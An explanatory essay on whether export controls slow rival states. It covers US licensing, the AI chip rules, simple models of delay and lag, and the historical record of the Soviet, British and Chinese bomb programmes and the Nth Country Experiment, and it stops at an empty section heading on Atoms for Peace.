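# Can export controls slow a rival? The nuclear record and the case of AI chips

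## What export controls do and how to judge them

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before anyone may send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. Most of the argument about such laws concerns dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The same machine tool, for example, can cut parts for a car or a submarine. The United States introduced its first peacetime controls in 1949, mainly against the Soviet bloc. Governments have since applied controls to states that might build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and, from 2022, to China's purchases of the chips used to train artificial intelligence (AI).

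Export controls are supply-side controls, which limit what a state can obtain rather than what it wants. Analysts have argued for decades about whether this slows a determined rival. The longest record comes from nuclear weapons, which only nine states have today. That record is easy to misread because a control that fails to stop a programme can still delay it by several years.

### From list to licence to enforcement

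The US system is typical. Officials list the goods that need a licence, and the entries can be very narrow. Coyne's *Measuring Effectiveness and the Evidence Act* gives the example of cooling systems for quantum computers, which are covered if they supply at least 600 microwatts of cooling power, at or below a tenth of a degree above absolute zero, for more than 48 hours. Exporters must also apply for a licence for an ordinary, unlisted item if they have reason to know that it will end up in a nuclear programme, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), a study for the US Congress.

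The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, tells exporters to start by working out whether the rules cover their item, finding its classification number and looking up the destination country. If the sale needs a licence, the firm applies to BIS, which shares the application with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Each department recommends approving it, denying it or returning it without action, and a dispute procedure settles disagreements. BIS can check the buyer beforehand and inspect the goods after they arrive. It also keeps an Entity List of foreign firms and people it regards as a security risk, and it investigates and penalises violators.

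The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers these controls, is a fairly small office. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a review by the US Congress's auditors, found that the licensing side of BIS had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, although Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the new controls on China had greatly increased its work. The enforcement side grew from 171 to 247.

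Outright refusals of export licences are rare. In 1992 the US government denied licences for goods worth about 0.1 per cent of the value of US exports, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. That figure understates the effect of the controls, since firms seldom apply for sales they expect the government to refuse.

Export controls can expand to cover more countries and rented computing power, as a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 shows. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), reports that exporters now need a licence to send advanced computing chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some US-owned buyers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited the risk that chips would be re-exported from those countries. The rule also covers chips in data centres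 that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, because a company that can rent chips has less need to import them.

One country's refusal achieves little if a foreign competitor fills the order, and the United States is the only source of very few of the technologies that weapon programmes need. Governments have therefore built several common arrangements:

- The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, binds its non-nuclear members not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.
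- The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting states formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, agrees common rules for nuclear exports. Its members undertake not to undercut one another's refusals.
- CoCom, the Western committee that coordinated controls on exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994, gave every member a veto over licences for listed goods, though *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) judges that it did not keep key technologies from the USSR.
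- CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 member states and covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, but leaves each government to decide its own licences.

### What the target can do about it

A state that meets a refusal can buy elsewhere, divert, make its own or do without. Most programmes do some of each.

Whether a rival can buy elsewhere depends on foreign availability, the extent to which suppliers outside the control sell the same thing. The Heritage Foundation's *A Need for Tighter Controls on High Tech Exports*, a Cold War paper, argued for stricter controls but conceded that controlling an item serves no purpose if truly comparable ones remain on sale elsewhere. The opposite condition is a choke point, an input that a capability needs and that few suppliers can provide. Kilcrease (2026), in *Hit It with Your Best Shot*, compared 20 cases of US economic pressure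 and found that a true choke point was the most critical condition for denying technology to a rival. Her clearest example of failure is the set of controls on Russia after 2022. The allies coordinated the controls unusually well, but ordinary microchips pass through many layers of distributors, China kept supplying chips, and Western electronics kept turning up in Russian weapons.

Diversion is the movement of a legally sold item to a forbidden user or use, and it overlaps with smuggling. Smuggling does not by itself prove that a control has failed. The Office of Technology Assessment listed five difficulties that a buyer still faces when enforcement is only partial. He must find an unscrupulous seller and pay extra. Illicit deals may not supply as much as he needs. He may get no spare parts or technical service. He may have to use more expensive production methods. The discovery of a single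 purchase may also alert the exporting states to the whole programme.

Indigenisation, or replacing imports with domestic production, is a slower response and the one that most worries critics of controls. A firm that can buy the best foreign machine has little reason to try a worse domestic one. Once a control cuts off the foreign machine, the domestic maker gains customers, revenue and practice, and keeps them even if the control later lapses.

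Doing without means reaching the goal with less of the controlled item, or settling for a more modest goal. In AI, it mostly means finding methods that need less compute, the computing power used to train and run models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that restrictions on chips will encourage smuggling, low-compute methods and domestic supply chains. It doesn't list buying chips elsewhere, presumably because the states that make them already take part in the controls.

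### Four possible effects

A control may stop a programme, delay it, raise its cost or lower the quality of what it produces. People who disagree about whether controls "work" often have different effects in mind.

Complete stops are the rarest outcome of export controls. The Office of Technology Assessment gives the example of exporting states blocking the transfer of solid-fuel missile technology from Argentina's Condor project to Iraq. Sometimes a control blocks one route and leaves another open. Pakistan gave up its early attempt to make plutonium when foreign help ended, but continued with uranium.

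Delay is how much longer a programme takes with a control than it would have taken without one. It was an official aim during the Cold War, when the National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* described controls as intended to "prevent or delay" improvements in the forces of the Soviet Union and its allies.

When export controls raise the cost of a weapon, they tend to lower its quality too. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that controls could not keep a determined state from making chemical weapons, but could make large quantities of high-quality nerve agent more expensive and more dangerous to produce. A state with combat aircraft can already deliver a crude weapon, so missile controls mainly affect refinements such as precision guidance and long range. The office expected controls to have little effect on biological weapons, because the basic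 equipment is common in the food and drug industries. It thought controls were most likely to work against nuclear weapons, because the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, known as fissile material, is hard and expensive to make.

Any of these gains must be weighed against the harm to the country that imposes the control. In 1958 the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that such measures should weaken the other side enough to justify the harm to one's own, including to its military strength. Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* quotes him and describes a case that seems to do badly on that test. US limits on satellite exports, which Congress aimed at China in 1999, helped European competitors, and the US share of the commercial satellite market fell from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005, though part of that fall must have come before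 the law. Controls can also reduce sales that no rule forbids. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau working paper, found that firms affected by the 2014 restrictions on Russia went on to export less of their other products, and less to other countries.

### Why the effects are hard to measure

Export controls delay a rival if it advances more slowly than it would have without them, but nobody can observe how fast that would have been. When Chinese firms produced advanced chips and a strong AI model despite US controls, many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. Kilcrease replies that the firms would probably have advanced faster with legal access to Western technology. She may well be right, but defenders of controls could say the same after any setback, so the argument is convincing only with some estimate of how fast the firms would otherwise have advanced.

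Comparing countries does not solve the problem, because governments refuse goods to the states they most suspect of wanting a weapon. A simple count would therefore show more weapon programmes among tightly controlled states than among the rest, and could make a useful control look useless or even harmful.

States that never try to build a bomb raise a different difficulty, because outsiders can't tell whether the obstacles put them off or they were never interested. People tend to interpret these cases according to what they already believe about why weapons spread. McGoldrick's *Nuclear Trade Controls* describes one camp that stresses motives, such as insecurity and prestige, and another that stresses technical capability. The first will count most of these states as uninterested, while the second will suspect that many of them found the job too hard. The Office of Technology Assessment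 held that it was "logical to assume" controls have some deterrent effect. That is a reasonable assumption, but the Office admitted that it could not estimate the size of the effect.

A rival can also lag for reasons other than export controls. According to Merton, the CIA estimated in 1986 that the Soviet chip industry was eight to nine years behind the American one. The agency called export controls only "possibly" a factor and blamed Soviet management more.

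Even basic trade figures are poor evidence of a control's effects. Coyne, who directs the BIS office that evaluates controls, showed that China's imports from Malaysia under the customs code that includes AI servers rose from $33.6 million in November 2023, just after the United States tightened its chip rules, to $405 million in December 2024. The rise could be due to diversion, as press reports suggest, but manufacturers had also been expanding their capacity in Malaysia, and the code covers other kinds of processing unit. For the quantum cooling systems, the nearest code covers parts of refrigerators and freezers. Exports to China under that code had fallen by 31.8 per cent since the control took effect, but Coyne sensibly drew no conclusion from the drop.

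The best way around these problems is to compare controlled goods with goods that were nearly controlled. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this using a 2007 US rule on dual-use exports to China. BIS had proposed to cover 77 product categories but dropped 18 of them after a review. The paper compares Chinese firms that had been importing products in the remaining 59 categories with firms that had been importing only products in the dropped ones.

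Imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent of their earlier average. Imports from the whole world fell by 55.4 per cent, so other suppliers did not make up the loss. But the same firms also moved towards indigenisation, raising their research spending by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent. Their Chinese suppliers' patent applications related to the controlled products more than quadrupled.

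The result may not carry over to goods with many sellers. BIS considered foreign availability when it chose which products to drop, so the ones it kept were probably harder to find elsewhere. Patents are also a measure of effort, so they do not show whether any Chinese weapon arrived sooner or later than it otherwise would have.

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1994 that controls "cannot completely block" the spread of weapons but can buy time. It thought the length of the delay was "probably impossible to quantify", so it considered what might have happened without controls. South Africa might have built dozens of bombs instead of six, and might then have been less willing to give them up. Iraq might have had a bomb before it invaded Kuwait in 1990. These are plausible conjectures, and they show that the value of a delay depends on what happens during it. According to the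 study, refusals to supply foreign technology probably helped slow the Argentine and Brazilian programmes until both countries were ready to join the non-proliferation system. The same delay would have been worth much less if neither government had changed its mind.

Simple arithmetic can at least show what the length of a delay depends on. The numbers in the two illustrations below are invented.

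### Illustration 1: a fixed target

Suppose a programme needs 100 units of a specialised machine and makes 10 a year at home. If it imports another 40 a year, it has 50 a year and finishes in 2 years. With no imports it takes 10 years, so a perfect control causes 8 years of delay. If the programme can smuggle in 10 a year, it has 20 a year and finishes in 5 years. Smuggling a quarter of the old imports therefore removes 5 of the 8 years of delay.

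| Units smuggled a year | Years to reach 100 | Years of delay left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 40 | 2 | 0 |

The time needed is the target divided by yearly supply, so when supply is very small, a small increase shortens the time a lot. The first few smuggled units therefore weaken the control most. Indigenisation can weaken it just as much. If the programme smuggles nothing but raises its home output by 5 units each year, it makes 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 units, and also finishes in 5 years.

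The target's own industry matters just as much. A state that makes 40 a year at home would need 1.25 years with imports and 2.5 years without them, so the same perfect control would delay it by only 15 months. A state that makes none at home and smuggles none would never finish. In this model, stopping a programme is the extreme case of delaying it, and requires cutting off all outside supply of something the target cannot make itself.

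### Illustration 2: a moving frontier

Competition in AI has no fixed end point, unlike a bomb programme, which can stop once it reaches the total it needs. The natural measure of export controls on AI chips is therefore how far the rival trails the leader.

Suppose the leader's compute grows g-fold every year, and the rival always has 1/R as much. The rival then has as much compute as the leader had L years ago, where g^L = R, so the lag is L = ln R / ln g. With a tenfold gap (R = 10) and fourfold yearly growth (g = 4), the lag is 1.7 years. If better methods let the rival get more from each chip, reducing the effective gap to fourfold, the lag falls to 1 year.

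Under this formula, a tenfold gap in compute amounts to a lag of less than two years, because frontier compute grows so fast. If compute only doubled each year, the same gap would mean a lag of 3.3 years. Leaks also do less damage here than in the first illustration, since a rival that doubles its compute by smuggling gains half a year, whatever the initial gap. Holding R constant assumes that the rival's compute grows as fast as the leader's. If a control held the rival's compute flat, the lag would grow by a year every year.

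Better methods shorten the lag only if the leader does not have them too. When both sides adopt them, the ratio between the two stays the same. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly argues that as AI algorithms improve, any given capability requires less and less compute, but those with more compute are very likely to stay ahead. So a chip control could preserve the leader's advantage for years and still fail to stop the rival from gaining a particular dangerous capability.

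## Britain, the Soviet Union and China: major powers refused nuclear help

The Soviet Union, Britain and China are the nuclear cases closest to export controls on a great-power rival. The United States kept its bomb programme secret from the Soviet Union throughout, and in 1946 it cut off Britain, its partner in building the first bombs. The Soviet Union helped China for about four years and then stopped. All three countries went on to test a bomb, but writers disagree about how much refusal slowed them. Some think it delayed them very little, because many physicists understood fission and a major power could order its industry to do the remaining work. Others point out that the Soviet programme was short of uranium and basic equipment in its early years and could progress only as fast as these arrived.

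### The attempt to corner uranium

All fissile material, including the plutonium made in reactors, starts as uranium. Before the Second World War uranium had few uses, so hardly anyone had prospected for it and most geologists thought it rare. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime US bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, set out to buy it up. According to the Historical Association, by the end of 1943 he controlled two of the three known sources, those in the Belgian Congo and Canada. The United States and Britain bought uranium through a joint body, the Combined Development Trust.

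In a secret letter to the US Secretary of War, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, Groves (1945) reported that the Trust's countries controlled 97 per cent of current uranium output. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, overstates this as 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. Looking ten years or more ahead, Groves also considered large low-grade deposits that a country might mine if it ignored the cost. He attributed only 35 per cent of these to the Trust's countries and the rest to Russia and Argentina. He wrote that complete control was impossible. The committee that heard his letter took some comfort from the poor quality of the Soviet ore. Its minutes, published by the Office of the Historian, record that mining such deposits would require "a revolution in extraction technique". The plan therefore depended a good deal on cost deterring the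 Soviet government from mining low-grade ore.

The Soviet Union was short of uranium. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor 2021) describes decades of underfunded prospecting that had found only scattered, low-grade ore, mostly in Central Asia. In spring 1945 the secret police, who ran the mines, counted 430 tons of available ore. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) puts the uranium content of much Soviet ore at 1 to 2 per cent, so 430 tons would have held between 4 and 9 tons of uranium. That is consistent with *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov 2000), which reports that Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, had seven tons of uranium oxide in May 1945. His first experimental reactor would need 46 tons of uranium.

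The Red Army's advance into Germany ended the immediate uranium shortage. Two Soviet physicists, Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, traced records from a Berlin factory to a tannery in Neustadt am Glewe, where they found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in barrels. Another team found nearly 100 tons at a uranium plant north of Berlin, even though American aircraft had bombed it. Kurchatov later put the total haul at 300 tons of oxide and other compounds, which was enough for the experimental reactor and the 150-ton first load of the plutonium-producing reactor. Groves's letter treated 100 tons of uranium and thorium as the smallest practical stock for an atomic project, so by that measure the Soviet Union had overcome his blockade several months before he wrote.

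The Soviet Union could have taken more uranium from Germany, but US troops removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from an area they were about to hand over to Soviet occupation, the historian David Holloway recounts in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Soviet forces still took over the mines at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia in 1945, and in 1946 surveyors found very large uranium deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. Most of the uranium for the early Soviet programme came from Eastern Europe.

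Refusing a sale can reveal information to the buyer. In January 1943 a Soviet purchasing agent ordered more than 450 pounds of uranium compounds from American firms. US officials turned the order down because uranium was on the list of critical war materials, but Groves had it approved. According to Oleynikov, Groves feared a refusal would let Moscow infer how far the American project had got. Groves also hoped to trace the shipment to the Soviet laboratory.

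### Physicists, spies and captured Germans

Secrecy held the Soviet Union back less than the uranium shortage did. In 1941 Khariton and a colleague, Yakov Zeldovich, calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile uranium. They worked from a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, had published openly. British work based on the same paper led to the MAUD report of July 1941, in which a government committee concluded that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb. A Soviet agent in London passed on the report, which reached Moscow that October. Holloway recounts that no one acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap.

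Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942. Even in the summer of 1945, with the first American test close, he and his ministers felt no urgency to speed it up, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). After Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb a crash programme on 20 August 1945, and he later told Kurchatov to spare no expense.

By then Kurchatov had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the US weapons laboratory. Fuchs also warned that plutonium undergoes spontaneous fission too readily for the simplest type of bomb, which Soviet scientists could not have discovered themselves because they had no plutonium. The first Soviet bomb followed the American design. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) reported estimates that Western informants saved the Soviet programme about two years. Khariton and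 Smirnov, in *The Khariton version*, reject the claim that the spies deserve the credit, and Holloway thinks Soviet physicists would have built a bomb without them, but more slowly.

Two years seems high for the bomb design alone. The plutonium-producing reactor did not start until June 1948, so a design that arrived in 1945 was of no use for some time. To save two years, the design would have had to spare the physicists work that would otherwise have lasted until 1951. The estimate is more plausible if it includes spies' help with production methods and with avoiding routes the Americans had found unpromising.

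That guidance also had drawbacks. Soviet scientists had favoured the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium. After Kurchatov read the intelligence reports in 1942, he turned to gaseous diffusion, in which pumps force a uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers and the lighter uranium-235 passes through slightly faster. The programme had blueprints of the American diffusion plant and knew that the method worked. Even so, the Soviet plant opened in 1948 with corroding pipes and leaking compressors, nearly 5,000 of which engineers had to replace. It reached 75 per cent enrichment, short of the 90 per cent its designers wanted, and the Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. The programme largely lacked tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and cannot get from documents.

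German specialists supplied some of that skill. Nikolaus Riehl, who had run uranium production for the German programme, helped set up the plant at Elektrostal, near Moscow, that made metal fuel for the reactors. A US intelligence assessment published by the National Security Archive ranked this work as the most important German contribution, ahead of a new barrier for diffusion plants. Captured and purchased equipment also helped. Until 1950 all the nickel wire for the barriers came from Germany, and engineers assembled the instruments for the first bomb test mainly from German parts.

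According to Khariton, Kurchatov thought the German uranium had saved the Soviet Union a year. Oleynikov estimates that German resources as a whole saved up to five. His estimate seems to be based on American forecasts that the Soviet Union would need ten years. The forecasters assumed that it would stay short of uranium, so their forecasts are weak evidence for how long the shortage would have lasted. Kurchatov's estimate is the better guide, though it is second-hand and covers only the uranium.

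### The forecast of mid-1953

US intelligence expected the controls to work better than they did. In October 1946 the Office of Reports and Estimates, the forerunner of the CIA's analysis directorate, predicted a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The office repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* adds that analysts again gave mid-1953 on 20 September, three days before President Truman announced the test.

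Steury traces much of the error to confidence in the uranium monopoly and in Western restrictions on equipment for processing uranium. (He dates those restrictions to April 1946 and attributes them to CoCom, although CoCom began work only in 1949.) A report of March 1948 assumed that the restrictions were working and concluded that Soviet atomic plants were short of laboratory equipment. The analysts also based their timetable on the American project and gave no weight to Soviet espionage.

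The analysts had evidence to the contrary. From late 1946 a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that his works was making very pure calcium, which chemists use to extract uranium metal from its compounds. By January 1947 the works was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. That was enough calcium to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. But the analysts believed that the Soviet Union had only 514 tons of uranium oxide available, which would have lasted less than nine months at that rate. They trusted their ore estimate, which came from pre-war geological surveys, and concluded that the programme must be going badly.

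Gordin found that outside the CIA, too, people with more access to secrets tended to give later dates for a Soviet bomb. In 1945 Groves, who knew more than anyone about the uranium purchases, gave estimates of up to 20 years, while the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz wrote in 1946 that another country could build a bomb in about five. Groves was right that the uranium shortage, ruined factories and the competing needs of civilians would slow the Soviet Union down, but he did not account for a government willing to force the project through despite all of them.

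### Britain after the 1946 Act

Britain already knew far more when it lost American help. Its government had decided in 1941 to build a bomb and had shared the MAUD report with American scientists. Under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, it merged most of its effort into the Manhattan Project. About two dozen British scientists went to Los Alamos, including William Penney, who later led the British bomb design. In September 1944, Churchill and Roosevelt privately agreed to keep cooperating after the war.

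Most members of Congress knew nothing of that promise when they passed the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The Act barred officials from giving other countries, even allies, information on making fissile material or weapons. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb anyway.

Britain could get the uranium it needed, because it was a partner in the Combined Development Trust and had a claim to half the Congo's ore. In January 1948 it even agreed to let the United States have all the Congo's output for two years in return for a limited exchange of technical information. Its scientists also knew how the plutonium bomb worked. But they knew much less about making plutonium, because the Americans had kept them away from the production reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, and from the chemical plant that separated the plutonium.

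British engineers therefore designed their own reactors and separation plant at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England. They began building in 1947, and the first reactor started in October 1950. Britain tested a plutonium bomb off north-west Australia on 3 October 1952. The first reactor at Hanford had taken about a year to build, compared with three at Windscale. The Act probably accounted for much less than two years of delay at this stage, because Hanford also had a vast workforce and priority for materials, while post-war Britain was short of money, steel and engineers, which American advice would not have supplied.

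Talks on restoring cooperation collapsed after British police arrested Fuchs in February 1950. In 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb, Congress amended the Act and the two governments resumed sharing weapon designs. By then the restriction protected little, and the Act had given Britain a strong reason to build an independent industry.

### China before and after the Soviet withdrawal

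In January 1955 China's leaders decided to build a bomb, though the country had very little of the industry that Britain or the Soviet Union could draw on. The Soviet Union provided a research reactor, trained Chinese scientists, helped prospect for uranium and began work on a diffusion plant at Lanzhou in the north-west. In October 1957 it promised a sample atomic bomb and the technical data for making one.

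The Soviet Union never delivered the sample bomb. In June 1959, as relations with China worsened, the Soviet leadership wrote that it would not send the bomb or the data. In July and August 1960 it recalled its advisers from across the Chinese economy, including some 200 from nuclear work, and many took their drawings with them. China was in the middle of a famine, and in 1961 its leaders argued over whether the country could afford to continue the nuclear program.

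China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. Washington, embarrassed at having failed to foresee the Soviet test in 1949, expected this one and, as Gordin notes, announced it a few weeks in advance. The lack of a Soviet sample bomb delayed China's test by nine months at most. The Lanzhou plant produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964, so China could not have tested a uranium bomb before then, even with a perfect design.

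The loss of the advisers mattered more. Soviet suppliers had delivered most of the machinery for Lanzhou before they left, but Chinese engineers then needed about three and a half years to bring the plant to weapons-grade output, compared with about three for the first Soviet plant. Advisers who had already started up such a plant would surely have shortened the work, perhaps by a year or more, though this estimate can't be tested. Plutonium production was delayed more. Work on the production reactor had barely begun in 1960, the reactor did not start until 1966, and China first tested a device containing plutonium in December 1968. The withdrawal caused only part of that delay, since China chose to put its scarce resources into Lanzhou first.

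After China's first atomic test, refusal seems to have made little difference. China tested a hydrogen bomb 32 months later, on 17 June 1967. The United States had needed more than seven years for the same step and the Soviet Union more than six. China had the advantage of knowing that a hydrogen bomb could be built, and by then it had its own supply of enriched uranium.

### What set the pace

Counting from the decision to make a full effort, the three programmes compare as follows.

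| Country | Full effort begins | First test | Time taken | Scarcest inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years | Uranium, instruments, pure materials |
| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | 5 years 9 months | Plutonium production skills, money, engineers |
| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | 9 years 9 months | Trained staff, industrial equipment |

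China received the most official help and took the longest to build a bomb, while the Soviet Union, which the United States tried hardest to stop, was the quickest. A review of Holloway's history in The New York Review of Books points out that the Soviet crash programme took about as long as the Manhattan Project. This comparison is the best evidence for the view that refusing help does little to slow a major power, but it is rough because the countries differed so much in industry, wealth and urgency. The Soviet Union also got a great deal of help, though it had to steal or seize most of it.

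Evidence from inside the Soviet programme supports the other view. Kurchatov first promised bombs for 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that they would be late. Some of the two-year delay reflected an over-optimistic schedule, and some came from faults in the reactors and the diffusion plant. The uranium shortage held the programme back mainly before the experimental reactor started in December 1946. The crash programme had begun in August 1945, so from then on the shortage can have delayed this reactor by 16 months at most, and probably by much less. During the war the shortage had made an American-type reactor impossible, but Stalin was then giving the project few resources of any kind.

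The shortage also made the bomb far more expensive. According to official figures given by Holloway, more than 600,000 people worked on the programme in 1951. About half were mining or prospecting for uranium, 200,000 of them in Eastern Europe. Steury gives a grade of 50 per cent uranium for the best Western ore. Miners working ore with 1 or 2 per cent must dig at least 25 times as much to get the same amount of uranium. Groves had written that Soviet ore would stay out of reach unless its owners completely disregarded the cost, which they did, partly by using prisoners.

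The two views are closer than they seem. Shortages of uranium and equipment did slow the Soviet programme, but the Soviet government could ease these shortages faster than the Americans expected. It is uncertain how far it could have done so without occupying half of Germany. Factories did not start processing poorer Soviet ores until 1947, so without the German and Czech uranium the programme would have taken at least a year longer, and quite possibly two or three.

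Scholars also disagree about whether another year or two would have mattered. Oleynikov argues that the time saved made Stalin bolder, and that without it the Korean War, which began ten months after the Soviet test, might have gone very differently. But Stalin had blockaded West Berlin in 1948, before he had a bomb, and Holloway thinks his policy was to show that the American monopoly did not frighten him.

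## The Nth Country Experiment: how much of the bomb was public knowledge

The Soviet Union, Britain and China all learned from people who had worked on earlier bombs. A smaller country with no spies or helpful ally might have to rely on published sources. Between 1964 and 1967, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, one of the two US laboratories that designed nuclear weapons, tested how far such a country could get. It hired young physicists who knew no secrets and asked them to design a bomb from published sources. The result matters for export controls because governments cannot withdraw information that has already been published.

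### Three physicists and a library

In the late 1950s, American analysts wondered which country would be the fourth to get the bomb. After France tested one in 1960, they began to speak of the "Nth country", and in March 1963 President Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Many people still believed that the bomb depended on a secret that a spy could carry abroad on a few sheets of paper. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer at Livermore, doubted this. He explains in the introduction to *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) that nobody had looked closely at the minimum a country would need to build a bomb.

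David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work in spring 1964, each half-time. Robert Selden joined full-time a year later, and Pipkorn left in 1966. All three had finished doctorates in 1964, on radioactive decay, solids and liquid helium. They had no training in the branches of physics that bomb designers use and knew little about reactors.

The physicists could read anything unclassified and ask the laboratory's staff for calculations and experiments. The staff used only published methods and volunteered nothing. Every question and answer had to be in writing, because a facial expression might have given something away. The physicists received security clearances because US law treats a new bomb design as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, whatever its sources.

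Their task was to design a "militarily significant" weapon for an imaginary small nation. They could have finished sooner with a uranium bomb of the Hiroshima type, but chose the harder plutonium type used at Nagasaki because they thought it had more potential and found it a more interesting problem. F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, who reviewed the design for the laboratory, remarked that a real government might care more about quick results. In this respect, the experiment probably overstates how long a country would need.

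The physicists had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and submitted the final one in December 1966. By then they had put in about three person-years, almost half of it on the final report and other paperwork. In April 1967 the laboratory gave them the results of an imaginary test. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which published the latest documents, Frank told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb. The physicists thought a country could trust their design without testing it, but they saw no way to trust an untested hydrogen bomb.

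Frank and his colleagues deliberately left out engineering, fabrication and the production of fissile material, which they called the first major technical problem. In one of the laboratory's appendices, C. R. Henry estimated that a reactor and processing plants to supply the plutonium would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. The plants would therefore have used roughly a hundred times as much labour each year as the whole design took.

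Frank put the three physicists in the top quarter of US physics PhDs and did not think that just any three physicists could have done the same. They also had Livermore's library and computers, which a small nation in 1964 would have struggled to match. Their report describes possible security leaks they noticed at the laboratory and in the open literature. The Department of Energy has blacked out the details, so outsiders can't tell whether these leaks helped them.

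### Would it have worked?

The US government partly declassified the summary report in 1995, and newspapers cited it in 2003 as proof that anyone could design a bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein objected in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), pointing out that in the declassified text only the physicists seemed sure that the design would work. Eby and Germain had checked it with computer programs that the physicists never saw, and their results disagreed with at least two of the physicists' figures. They also found the design extremely sensitive to something about which the physicists had little firm information, and judged the physicists' confidence in the size of the explosion "unwarranted". Wellerstein guessed that it would be a few kilotons at most. He gave little weight to Frank's remark about Hiroshima, which Dobson had repeated to a journalist decades later and which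 could cover a wide range of sizes.

The documents released in 2025 weaken part of this objection. In his introduction to the 1968 briefings, Frank told officials that the experiment had succeeded, and that its success was one of only two facts about it that were not secret. A State Department official who had already heard a briefing described the design as "workable". Dobson and Selden also presented it at the CIA and at Los Alamos, where the designers had the expertise to recognize a bomb that would not work. So the laboratory regarded the experiment as a success at the time, although Frank was not a neutral judge because he had helped to run it. The bomb would probably have gone off, but nothing released so far gives the size of the explosion.

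The Department of Energy also withheld the bibliography, although every item in it was public. Dobson and Selden told their audiences that much of the difficulty was working out which questions to ask, and even a list of public sources would save another country some of that work.

### The Smyth Report, 1945

The physicists thought they had two advantages over the scientists of wartime Los Alamos. They knew from the bombing of Hiroshima that a bomb could work, and they could read everything published since 1945. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, quotes General Groves's 1945 testimony that "the big secret" was that "the thing went off". Governments chose to release much of the published literature, starting within days of the bombing.

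On 12 August 1945, three days after the destruction of Nagasaki, the US government released an official history of the bomb project by Henry DeWolf Smyth, a physicist at Princeton. President Truman personally approved the release. Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, describes two motives. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had proposed the history, wanted citizens to know enough to make decisions about atomic energy. Groves wanted a clear boundary between public and secret information. About 500,000 people had worked on the project, and he feared that if they did not know what they could say, many small leaks would end its secrecy. They could now discuss anything in the book, while the Espionage Act covered the rest. Critics argued that the book helped the Soviet Union too much, and the British agreed to publication only under pressure.

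The Smyth Report revealed less than its critics feared. Smyth could include only what was already known, fairly obvious or of no real use in making a bomb. In a letter quoted in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012), he lists what was cut: all the work on turning fissile material into a weapon, the metallurgy and much of the chemistry. Basic nuclear physics stayed in. The published version has only two paragraphs on Hanford, the plutonium production site that had used about a fifth of the project's resources.

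### Atoms for Peace and the Geneva conference, 1955

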